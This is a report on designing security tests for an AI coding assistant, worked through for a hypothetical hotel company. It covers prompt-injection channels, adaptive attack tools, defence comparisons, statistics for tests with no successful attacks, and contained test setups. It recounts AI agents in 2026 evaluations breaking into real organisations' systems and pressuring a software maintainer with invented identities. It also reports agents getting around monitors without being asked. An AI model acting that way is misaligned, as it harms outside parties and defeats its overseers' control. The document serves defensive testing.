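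| Entry channel | Guests' details leave | Key or private file leaves | Unwanted program runs | Protected records change | Saved setting affects next session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error report | Manual, build | Edits, laptop | Auto, build | Manual, laptop | Edits, build |
| Booking record | Edits, laptop | Auto, build | Manual, laptop | Edits, build | Auto, laptop |
| Public issue | Auto, build | Manual, laptop | Edits, build | Auto, laptop | Manual, build |
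| Proposed change | Manual, laptop | Edits, build | Auto, laptop | Manual, build | Edits, laptop |
| Tool description | Edits, build | Auto, laptop | Manual, build | Edits, laptop | Auto, build |
| Tool response | Auto, laptop | Manual, build | Edits, laptop | Auto, build | Manual, laptop |

Every row and column contains all three modes and both places, and each mode appears in both places. These cases cover 100% of the pairs, 56% of the triples (120 of 216) and 17% of the full combinations (30 of 180). A team that reports "100% coverage" therefore has to say whether it counted pairs, triples or full combinations.

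A large set of tests can have gaps even when experts wrote it. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues describe spacecraft software for which engineers had prepared more than 7,000 tests. The engineers had chosen the tests carefully, but without aiming to cover combinations. The tests included every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables and missed at least one combination for each of the other pairs.

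### Why an attacker may break the rule

NIST's evidence comes from accidental faults, whereas an attacker deliberately searches the places where a tester is least likely to look. *RACC* (2026), a paper on safety tests for language models, makes the related point that complex attacks often exploit several factors together, particularly in uncommon combinations. The share of failures that need three or more factors may therefore be higher under attack than in NASA's software.

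The build-server attack that Adversa AI demonstrated, for example, needed a proposed code change, a hostile program and the build server, where Claude Code skips the trust prompt. The 30-case table pairs a proposed change with an unwanted program only once, on a laptop. The team might see the trust prompt there, record a pass and never learn that the build server doesn't show one. A 90-case set covering every triple would have included that pair on the build server too.

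A model's responses vary, so each combination needs repeated tests, whereas one test per combination is usually enough for a conventional program.

The wording of the attack is also a factor, and it has no fixed list of values. Two error reports can fill the same cell of the table and have very different chances of success, so a team should try several attacks in each cell. The pairwise table is a minimum that keeps a team from overlooking whole areas, but it can't show that the remaining combinations are safe.

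### Adding the connected servers

The four factors don't show which server an attack came through. Each of the company's five servers can be hostile, exploitable or merely a carrier of someone else's text, which gives 15 cases. The current scope excludes hostile pages carried by the documentation search and guests' messages carried by the team chat, so the team would report 13 cases tested and two excluded.

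Data can also flow from one server to another. Five servers form 20 ordered pairs, and the risk depends on the direction. If text in the error tracker leads the model to query the database, a guest may obtain other people's bookings. In the opposite direction, a booking record might lead the model to change or delete crash reports. In each case, the team plants text through one server and looks for an effect at the other.

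Little published evidence shows whether these 20 cases are redundant. Huang and colleagues tested attacks that combined two tools on the same server. They also argue, without testing it, that attacks between servers largely extend the same mechanism. That may be right, but separate servers can have different owners, accounts and access rights, and any of these differences could stop an attack or make it worse.

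Testing pairs of servers still doesn't cover the theft that worries the hotel company most, because that attack runs through the error tracker, the database and the code host. Five servers form 60 ordered chains of three. The team can't test them all thoroughly, so it should use its data-flow diagram to pick the chains that bring in outside text, reach private data and end somewhere an outsider can read.

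### Shipped defaults and unattended runs

Combinatorial testing gives all settings equal weight, but most people keep the defaults. In the KAIST study, attacks ran commands in five of the eight coding assistants under default settings. Yet only five of the 30 cases in the pairwise table use auto mode on a laptop, the setup most of the company's developers will use.

The first minimum requirement is therefore to test all 30 pairs of channel and harm in the default laptop configuration. The second is to test the same pairs in an unattended run on the build server, exactly as the company has configured it. If the build server also uses auto mode, these 60 cases include ten from the pairwise table, and the table's other 20 cases cover the remaining modes.

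| Part of the plan | Cases |
|---|---|
| Every channel–harm pair on a laptop with default settings | 30 |
| Every channel–harm pair in an unattended run on the build server | 30 |
| Pairwise cases in the other two permission modes | 20 |
| Every server in each of its three roles | 15 |
| Every ordered pair of servers | 20 |
| Total | 115 |

The first three rows total 80 cases, close to the 90 needed to cover every triple. A 90-case set covers unusual settings better, but it could leave half of the channel–harm pairs untested in the default laptop configuration. An attacker is more likely to encounter the defaults, so the 80 cases are probably the better use of time. A company whose developers often change modes might reasonably choose the 90.

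An unattended run can also cause harm after it finishes. Promptfoo recommends looking for delayed effects, such as a scheduled job the agent created to send data out later. The team should therefore trigger another build after each hostile run on the build server and watch what that build does.

### Results with and without safeguards

The third requirement is to test the product both with and without its safeguards. He et al. tested three published defences this way on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents. Without any defence, 52.4% of their attacks succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis summarise how many distinct vulnerabilities each defence removed.

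| Defence | How it works | Attacks that still succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can recognise it | 45.9% | 7.3% |
| MELON | Repeats the run with the user's request masked and looks for actions that don't depend on it | 51.0% | 18.8% |
| PI-Guard | Uses a trained model to detect injections | 42.0% | 12.5% |

Of the three defenses, MELON removed the most distinct vulnerabilities but hardly changed the attack success rate. A developer who looked only at success rates would have ranked it last. None of the three defenses reduced the number of injection methods that worked, so an attacker blocked on one route could have used the same method on another.

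Customers can't usually switch off a safeguard that runs on the model provider's computers, so the provider has to publish that comparison. The hotel company can vary the controls it owns, such as the sandbox and the list of permitted network addresses. It should do this only in the test environment and record which control stopped each attack.

### Attackers who adapt, and attacks with several steps

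The fourth requirement is an adaptive attacker. Damianakis and Psounis cite an evaluation of twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. A release test that only replays old attacks could therefore give a weak product an excellent score.

He and colleagues also found that existing automated attackers succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts on agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash, while ASPIRE succeeded in 54.1%. The comparison favours ASPIRE because it could choose the user's request and the intended harm as well as the hostile text, whereas the others had to work with the benchmark's fixed tasks. Real attackers have less control than ASPIRE but more than the others. A hotel guest, for example, can't choose what a developer types, but can choose what to attack and wait for a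 suitable request.

The attacker should also vary its methods. Damianakis and Psounis's program, AutoPI, works through a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, in six classes that include obscuring the text, imitating the format of a conversation, and giving the model a social reason to comply. The program writes one attack for each entry and revises those that fail using feedback from another model. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, it found working attacks for more than 90% of the catalogue's techniques, while no rival program exceeded 65%. This comparison may favor AutoPI because it uses the same catalogue to write its attacks and to score coverage. The researchers acknowledge this problem and try to check for it.

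AutoPI's full search allows up to 529 attempts per scenario, or up to 60,835 runs for the 115 cases. A more realistic minimum is one attempt from each of the six classes in every case, or 690 runs. The team can then spend the rest of its time revising failed attempts in the most serious cases. It should continue after the first success, because stopping there would miss other methods that work.

The fifth requirement is to test complete attack chains as well as single steps. *DREAM* (2025) scores the two separately, since an agent can block many individual malicious steps and still let the overall attack through. At the hotel company, the assistant might block 75% of the suspicious database queries by refusing three out of four, but still leak the guests' details by answering the fourth.

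When an attack chain fails, the team should record how far it got. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) scores this by how much of the planned sequence of malicious tool calls the agent completed. If the chain stopped at the sandbox, the team can start another run from the next step, as though the sandbox had failed. This shows how much damage a single faulty update to the sandbox would allow.

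### Real effects and ordinary work

The sixth requirement is to judge success by what happened to files, accounts and services. ASPIRE confirms a vulnerability only when fixed rules show that the harmful effect occurred and the record of the run links it to the planted text. A language model helps interpret unclear cases, but its output alone isn't enough to confirm a vulnerability. Promptfoo recommends similar evidence, including fingerprints of the test files that the agent mustn't edit. If the program that checks those files leaves no report, the run counts as a failure.

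Some well-known benchmarks can't meet this requirement. IPI Arena, the public release of Gray Swan's IPI benchmark, has 41 scenarios, 15 of them involving coding, and uses a language model to simulate the tools' responses. Its scores can show that a model attempted a harmful action, but not whether the action would have succeeded on a real code host or database.

The team also has to publish its definition of success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that the success rate for attacks in which the user tries to make a model misbehave depends on the criteria for success, the range of goals and the conditions of the attack. The same applies to a coding assistant. A 5% success rate for "the assistant read the key" isn't comparable with 5% for "the key reached an outside server".

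The last requirement is to check that the assistant can still do its job, because a product that refuses every request would pass all 115 attack cases. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes when there is no attack, to show how much usefulness is lost when a safeguard is added. The loss can be large, as it was when Maloyan and Namiot forbade data from moving between MCP servers. The hotel company could test for this by giving the assistant the same set of old bugs, whose correct fixes it already knows, under each combination of safeguards.

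### What to test first when time is short

A small company may not have time for 115 cases. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that testers with limited resources often order their cases and run as many as they can. This is better than deleting cases at the start, because the remaining cases show what the team didn't cover.

Sinha and colleagues recommend estimating the value of each asset and the likelihood of an attack on it before testing begins. For a coding assistant, testers can roughly rank the risks by how many people can write to the entry channel, whether the company can undo the harm, and whether any technical control guards against the attack. Estimates of likelihood will be uncertain, so a severe and irreversible harm should stay near the top even if the attack seems improbable.

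At the hotel company, the first case might be an error report that leads the laptop assistant to publish guests' details. Any guest can submit such a report, and the company can't take the details back once someone has copied them. The next might be a proposed change that starts a program on the build server, since any stranger can propose a change and the build server holds the signing key. A vague request to clean up old records would also rank high, because it needs no attacker. A hostile server that changes a saved setting could come a little later, because fewer people can supply one.

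If the team has time for only about a dozen cases, it can use base choice, which starts with one common configuration and changes one factor at a time. Starting from an error report, the theft of guests' details, auto mode and a laptop, the team would try each of the other five channels, four harms, two modes and one place. Including the starting case, this makes 13 cases, which cover 46% of the pairs in the table.

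Base choice can work better than you would expect from that percentage. In their paper on measuring coverage, Kuhn and colleagues cite a study in which researchers inserted 128 faults into five programs. Base choice found as many of the faults as larger test sets that covered every pair. It also makes results easier to explain, because each case changes only one factor from the starting case. But like all small plans, it is weak against an attacker, who can change several things at once. For example, the 13 cases would never combine a proposed change with the build server.

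### Changes that require another test

A test result applies to the product as it was on the day of the test. Harness developers release new versions often, so repeating all 115 cases after every update would be impractical. The company should decide in advance how much of the test to repeat after each kind of change.

| Change | Why it matters | Smallest repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | A newer model can be easier to attack, as Huang and colleagues found in Claude Desktop | All 115 cases |
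| New harness release | Claude Code's trust prompt lost its warning about MCP servers in version 2.1 | Start-up checks, the 13 base-choice cases on both laptop and build server, and every attack that succeeded before |
| Added server | The server brings its own text and can exchange data with the other five | 13 new cases: three roles and ten flows |
| Altered tool description | The model reads the new text, which may contain instructions | The server's three roles and its eight flows to and from the others |
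| Changed permission default | Developers may stop approving actions without having chosen to | All 30 channel–harm pairs in the new default mode |

A new model needs the fullest retest because improving it in one area can make it worse in another. Damianakis and Psounis report that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow hostile instructions in text a user had pasted. They also cite an experiment in which the success rate of one family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after researchers added a narrow set of different attacks to the model's training. A team that retested only the channels its supplier claimed to have improved could miss such a loss.

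Switching to another existing model also counts as introducing a new model. *AgentAssay* warns that the same agent can behave very differently with another model, partly because models have different conventions for calling tools. If developers can choose from three models and the team has tested one, its model coverage is a third. The company can test the other two or remove them from the menu.

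These rules work only if the company notices the change. A remote server's owner can rewrite a tool description without telling anyone, and a harness may update itself in the background. The company can store a fingerprint of every tool description and check each day that it still matches. It can also record the model and harness versions at the start of every session. If a fingerprint changes, the company can disconnect the server until the 11 test cases for an altered description have passed.

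## What does a test with no successful attacks prove?

If the hotel company runs all 115 cases and no attack succeeds, the team knows that those attacks failed against that version of the product. How confident it can be that the next attack will also fail depends on how many different attacks it tried, how it chose them, and whether its scoring would have noticed a success. In August 2026, Anthropic and an outside researcher published results on Claude Code's auto mode within three weeks of each other. The two results seem at first to conflict.

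### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code against indirect prompt injection. The test covered auto mode, which uses classifiers to reduce approval prompts (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, 2026). Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused an irreversible, harmful action outside a test, such as leaking sensitive data, financial fraud or phishing for credentials. On 7 August, Anthropic reported that none of the 720 attempts had worked on Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

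Trajectory Labs also ran the scenarios with permission checks bypassed, and on OpenAI's Codex. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published rates, assuming each model faced 720 attempts in each setting.

| Model | Setting | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 2,160 |
| Three Claude models | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average | About 2 of 2,160 |
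| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The result of zero successful attacks is more credible because the same scenarios often succeeded against Codex. That shows the attacks could work and the scoring could detect them. Without such a comparison, a clean result might only mean that the attacks were broken.

The second row, however, shows that the test provides little evidence about auto mode itself. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it, so auto mode had only about two left to stop. Even if it made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that both successful attacks would occur in the bypassed runs.

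Trajectory Labs used its own MCP tools to connect both products to a browser, so the tests didn't include the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. Anthropic therefore advises readers to treat the figures as measuring the model, not every safeguard a customer might have.

Some Anthropic staff made broader claims. In July, Cat Wu told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". After the results appeared, Willison asked for more independent confirmation. He described a hypothetical software package whose setup instructions send the assistant to a second, malicious package, and wrote that he couldn't see how auto mode would stop this attack.

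### An attack from outside the set

On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that asking Claude Code to summarise a web page could end with it running an attacker's program on the developer's computer. He used Opus 5 in auto mode. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two configurations of a second version succeeded in three of five and four of five.

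Rehberger's program opened the calculator, a common and harmless way to prove that code has run. A real attacker could have used the same access to steal keys. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he considers the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, a commentary with the same title as Rehberger's post, Willison (2026) points out that the safety mechanism had become part of the failure. Crosley's explanation is that stopping a program after a compromise looks much like a destructive action to a classifier.

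Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and did not treat the behaviour as a vulnerability. In Rehberger's paraphrase, it called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

Accounts differ on the rest of the reply. Crosley attributes to Anthropic the view that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of outgoing network traffic. The Next Web presents this as Rehberger's own argument and adds that Anthropic had not commented publicly on the finding. Anthropic's other publications are at least compatible with Crosley's version. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes auto mode as a way to compensate for defences that aren't available in the environment. In the August announcement, it also acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production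 systems themselves.

That warning comes near the end of a long post that presents the zero as evidence for making auto mode the default. According to Crosley, Rehberger sees the zero and the reply to his report as mixed messages. Crosley defends the reply as honest but thinks Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product. That criticism seems fair, since a customer who saw only the zero would have little reason to add a sandbox.

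### How high could the true rate be?

A clean test can't show that the success rate is zero, but it can make a high rate unlikely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 720 attempts, the bound is 0.42%. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would have included at least one successful attack. A quick approximation of the bound is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

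The calculation assumes that all attempts are independent. But ten attempts at one scenario share a task and an attack, so the last nine may add little information to the first. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, *n* is 72 and the bound rises to 4.1%. This is an upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

The truth may lie between the two. When measurements are repeated, survey statisticians estimate the number of independent ones by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the number of attempts per scenario, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

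| Similarity within a scenario (*ρ*) | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.79% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

A test with no successes can't be used to estimate *ρ*, because every scenario gave the same result. The cautious bound is therefore 4.1%. Pooling the three Claude models would lower the attempt-level bound to 0.14%, but they all faced the same 72 scenarios, so pooling doesn't make the attacks more varied.

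The number of independent cases could be even lower than 72. If the testers built their scenarios from 12 basic tricks, with six versions of each, the number might be closer to 12, and the bound would be 22%. Anthropic's post doesn't describe the scenarios in enough detail to check this.

The difference between the bounds matters most when an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 0.42% per attempt, a hotel guest would need about 165 independent attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 17 at 4.1%.

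### Attempts are not alike

Anthropic's Shade test of Opus 5 shows how uneven the scenarios can be. Its coding attacks succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.56% chance, the probability of at least one success in a scenario would be

1 − (1 − 0.0056)²⁰⁰ = 67%,

and about 27 of the 40 scenarios would have broken. Only 13 did. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap.

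The successes in the computer-use test were even more concentrated. At a uniform rate of 0.54%, attacks would have succeeded in about nine of the 14 scenarios, but all the successes came from one. Some scenarios may be easier to attack, and an adaptive attacker can also produce clusters by repeating a method that has worked. In both cases, attempts within a scenario are not independent, so the 0.42% bound is too optimistic for a test with the same structure.

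A team with a fixed number of runs will usually learn more from a clean result if it spreads the runs over more scenarios. Suppose 2% of all possible scenarios contain an attack that always works. A test of 72 different scenarios would have a 77% chance of including at least one, however often the team repeated each scenario. A test of 720 would almost certainly include one. Repeats are still useful for estimating how reliably a given attack works, and they take much less effort than writing new scenarios.

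A team needs 299 independent scenarios with no successful attack to show with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 1%. It needs 2,995 to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

### Why both results can be true

Rehberger's attack succeeded in three of five runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 95%, so the attack might work once in seven attempts or nearly every time. Across all versions of the attack, ten of 15 runs succeeded, but pooling different versions raises the same problem as pooling scenarios.

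Even so, luck is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. If his main attack succeeded only 4.1% of the time, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in 1,500. At 0.42%, it would be less than one in a million. His five runs are enough to show that this attack succeeds far more often than the bounds from the Trajectory Labs test suggest.

The 0.42% and 4.1% bounds apply only to attacks like those in the 72 scenarios, and Rehberger's was not among them. Running the same scenarios another thousand times wouldn't extend the bounds to kinds of attack that the testers didn't sample.

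His attack may well be of that kind. Willison agreed with a reader who argued that it isn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never follows malicious instructions from the website. He calls it a "confused environment attack", in which the assistant's surroundings make a reasonable action harmful. A set of indirect prompt injection scenarios could exclude such attacks by definition. These attacks were already public before the July test, since the 0DIN demonstration in June also relied on hostile text that the model never read.

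Crosley adds that auto mode judges actions one at a time, while the danger in Rehberger's attack came from how the actions combined. Each action was defensible by itself. Test scenarios in which the final action is plainly harmful would therefore be easier for auto mode.

The overall success rate depends on the mix of attacks. Suppose a share *w* of attacks are of a kind the test didn't include, and these succeed 60% of the time while the rest always fail. The overall rate is then 0.6*w*, or 3% if *w* is 5%. We can't estimate *w* from the test, because attackers choose it, and someone who has read Rehberger's post can use his method every time.

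Auto mode's scores have changed with the sample before, as when Ji and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous tasks. A test of hostile text also misses failures that happen without an attacker. Crosley describes EvasionBench, a September 2026 benchmark of 50 tasks that each require an operation a monitor forbids. With three attempts per task, agents got around the monitor in up to 88% of cases, although nobody had asked them to.

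### Attackers who respond to the defence

Trajectory Labs tested the newer models with a fixed set of attacks that had been through a round of optimisation against Opus 4.7. Nobody revised the attacks after seeing how auto mode responded.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), the evaluation that Damianakis and Psounis cite, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The near-zero attack success rates that the defences' developers first reported often came from fixed sets of attacks. Nasr and colleagues used methods that adapt to the target (gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, random search and human red teaming), and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

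The human part of the study was a competition with more than 500 participants. People can change their whole approach after a failure, while an automated search may keep refining one idea.

The study covers the defences and models of 2025, including some research prototypes, and gives no success rate for auto mode. It shows that near-zero results against fixed attacks poorly predicted how those defences would perform against a determined attacker. A claim that newer defences are different needs support from an adaptive test.

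A human attacker can also learn from fixes. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security reported several flaws in Claude Code's GitHub component. Each time Anthropic fixed one, he learned from the fix what was now blocked and where to look next. By the last round, he could recover secrets by a route that none of the earlier fixes had closed and that didn't connect to an attacker's server.

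Meged says that each fix closed the hole he had reported. After each fix, a retest that replayed only the reported attack would have found no successes, even though the next attack was still possible. He also thinks that paying for flaws one at a time can lead a company to treat each as closed when the underlying weakness remains.

After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, Apollo Research retested it with a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Such a result is good evidence that a repair works beyond the known examples. To learn what an attacker could do after studying the new classifier, a team would have to let its attackers see the classifier's decisions and try again.

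### Missed successes

A test can also report zero successful attacks because its scoring missed the ones that worked. False alarms can't explain a zero, since each one would have been counted as a success.

If the scorer recognises only 80% of real successes, the bound for 720 independent attempts rises from 0.42% to about 0.52%. This increase is modest because the calculation assumes that misses are random. If the scorer can't recognise one kind of harm at all, extra runs won't help. For example, a scorer that reads only the assistant's final answer might see a web page summary and miss a program running in the background.

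OpenAI found this kind of systematic error in a system that monitored its agents. According to Crosley, a review in September 2026 uncovered external network access that the monitor had scored too leniently. The monitor sometimes treated an agent's failure to get useful information as a sign that the agent had not reached the internet. A network log would have recorded the connection even if the agent got nothing useful from it.

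Researchers often check successes more carefully than failures. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of attempts to make Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 give harmful answers, had three judge models re-grade every apparent success. Re-grading removes false alarms, which suits a study with many successes, but it misses any success that the first scorer marked as a failure.

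After a test with no successful attacks, the second check has to cover the attempts graded as failures, and a sample may not be enough. If a team re-graded a random 100 of 720 apparent failures and found no mistakes, the grading could still have missed up to about 20 successful attacks, at the same 95% confidence. Re-grading all 720 or checking the logs for each forbidden effect would be better.

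The team can also test the scorer by giving it runs in which the harm is known to have occurred. If the scorer recognises all 20 of 20 such runs, it probably detects at least 86% of harms of that kind. The runs should include harms that are easy to miss, such as a changed setting or a file sent out through a permitted service.

Evidence from real use can also miss harm. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, Anthropic found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded only these flagged sessions, so any harm the pipeline missed was not counted. The comparison therefore holds for all sessions only if the pipeline misses harm about equally often in both modes.

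### What a report should disclose

Anthropic published more than a percentage for the Trajectory Labs test, but readers still lack some of the details they need to interpret the result of zero successful attacks.

| What readers need | What Anthropic's post provides |
|---|---|
| Number of scenarios and repeats | 72 scenarios, ten attempts each |
| Product version and settings | Claude Code 2.1.205 in auto mode, with the models at high effort |
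| How the testers developed the attacks | Optimised against Opus 4.7, and new to the models in the test |
| Results without the safeguard | 0.09% on average with permission checks bypassed |
| Evidence that the attacks can work | Successes against Codex |
| Kinds of attack in the set | Examples of the harms, but no list of methods |
| How the scorer detected success, and its error rate | No description |
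| Whether attackers could revise their attacks against auto mode | No adaptive round described |

On 1 September, after both tests, Anthropic released Claude Code version 2.1.257, which narrowed what auto mode approves and added a prompt before the first file read outside the working folders. Crosley notes that Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that either change would stop Rehberger's attack. Someone would have to repeat the attack on the new version to find out.

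A report of a successful attack needs the same details. "Up to 80%" means four successes in five runs against one version, in whichever of two configurations had the higher success rate. Reporting the count would have let readers see how uncertain the figure was.

If the hotel company ran each of its 115 cases six times without a success, it could report "no successes in 690 attempts across 115 cases" and list the versions, attack methods and exclusions. The formula would give an upper bound of 2.6% for 115 independent cases. The company shouldn't present this figure as the chance that a real attack will succeed, because the team chose the cases to cover the scope, not at random from the attacks that outsiders would try.

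## How can a realistic test avoid harming outside systems?

The team designed each of the hotel company's 690 attempts to make an assistant do something harmful, so it matters where they run. Testing on live services can reveal faults that don't appear in imitations, but an attack that works on a live service has a real effect, possibly on people who never agreed to take part. A test can also reach many organisations, as in Tenet's trials, where assistants at more than 100 of them acted on planted reports.

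The hostile text can also do harm by itself. An instruction that the team posts in a public repository could mislead a stranger's coding assistant as easily as the company's own.

### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

Several AI developers and evaluators found in 2026 that their agents had attacked real systems during tests. Most of these tests measured cyber capability and were not tests of coding products. In a cyber evaluation, the tester tells a model to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model usually runs without the filters that stop customers from misusing it.

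Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests run with Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

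In the most serious case, the test's fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude targeted the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, Claude uploaded a malicious Python package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The third case affected a company that Claude found while scanning about 9,000 targets. The first two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything.

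Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs, but the review missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the name clash to human oversight, since the real domain was little known and the initial check missed it. Irregular traces the problem to one evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular also says it has no evidence that any customer was breached. A professor quoted by The Record objected that this assurance covers the AI developers who hired Irregular, not the outside organisations.

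The AI Incident Database's *Meta AI Model Reportedly Exploited Security Vulnerability in Real Third-Party Service* (2026) describes a similar case at Meta, in which a misconfigured evaluation from the company Irregular left a model online and the model affected one outside service. Meta had not publicly confirmed the full account. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* also lists Google and China's Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents.

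At OpenAI, the isolation failed. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software packages, which was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in that service. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI had not applied its usual product safeguards or its monitoring of models' reasoning to these evaluations.

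The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left internet access open so agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

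Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, while AISI reports them in about one run in 12. The models, tasks and internet settings differed, so neither rate predicts what would happen in a coding test. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

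### What carries over to coding assistants

Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where a developer asks for a bug fix rather than an attack. The product around the model can also reduce the risk. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. Anthropic found that auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of its three main incidents.

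A thorough release test includes runs with safeguards switched off, which removes some of the protection for outside systems. It also deliberately gives the model hostile instructions, so it needs containment even if the model would never attack anyone unprompted.

Broken tasks can also lead an assistant to go outside the limits of a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. At AISI, some prompts wrongly led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules, although it also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions. If the hotel company asks for a bug fix while the test database is offline, the assistant may start looking elsewhere for the data. A tester should therefore complete each task by hand before giving it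 to the assistant.

### Building a contained test

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, testers run the test in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and they verify this before every evaluation. The table adapts this idea to a coding assistant. The decoy keys, disposable accounts and written permission are additions based on reasoning, not on that source.

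| Measure | What it prevents | What realism it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Real server software with invented data | Exposure of real guests | Invented records lack the oddities of real ones |
| Marked decoy keys | Theft of a working credential | An attack may stop when the key fails |
| Disposable accounts | Damage to the company's own accounts | New accounts have no history and may have tighter limits |
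| A short list of permitted network addresses | Contact with outsiders | Attacks that need other sites fail unless the team imitates those sites |
| Written permission from service owners | Tests on systems whose owners haven't agreed | Owners may forbid some attacks or watch the accounts more closely |
| Logs outside the assistant's reach | Harm that nobody notices | Very little |
| Automatic stop conditions | A small leak that grows | The team doesn't see the attack's later steps |
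| Clean-up after each run | Leftovers that affect outsiders or later runs | Delayed effects need a test of their own |
| A disclosure plan | Affected people finding out late or never | None |

Blocking every outside network address is simple but can spoil the result. If the sandbox stops the assistant from sending a key to the attacker's server, the team can't tell whether the product would have stopped it. The team should instead put a stand-in for that server inside the test network, at the address used in the hostile text. The test network also needs its own DNS server, because name lookups can carry data out. The team can fill a local copy of the package registry in advance, then disconnect it from the internet. OpenAI's incident shows why disconnecting it matters.

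Invented names also need checking. Irregular now plans to recheck them before each run, because someone may register a matching domain after the test is written. A team can avoid this problem by using a name ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, but the model may recognise it as a test name. A domain the team buys is more realistic and costs little.

Anthropic advises evaluators to state the test's limits in every prompt and to phrase them as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. Anthropic had made a false claim about the environment in its own test, which may have led Claude to question whether the systems it reached were real.

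This advice suits tests in which testers order a model to attack something. In a coding test, the extra sentence could change the result, because the hotel company's developers wouldn't normally type it. The team can instead enforce the limit through the network and give the written scope to the monitor. Any such rule already in the project's instruction file should stay there.

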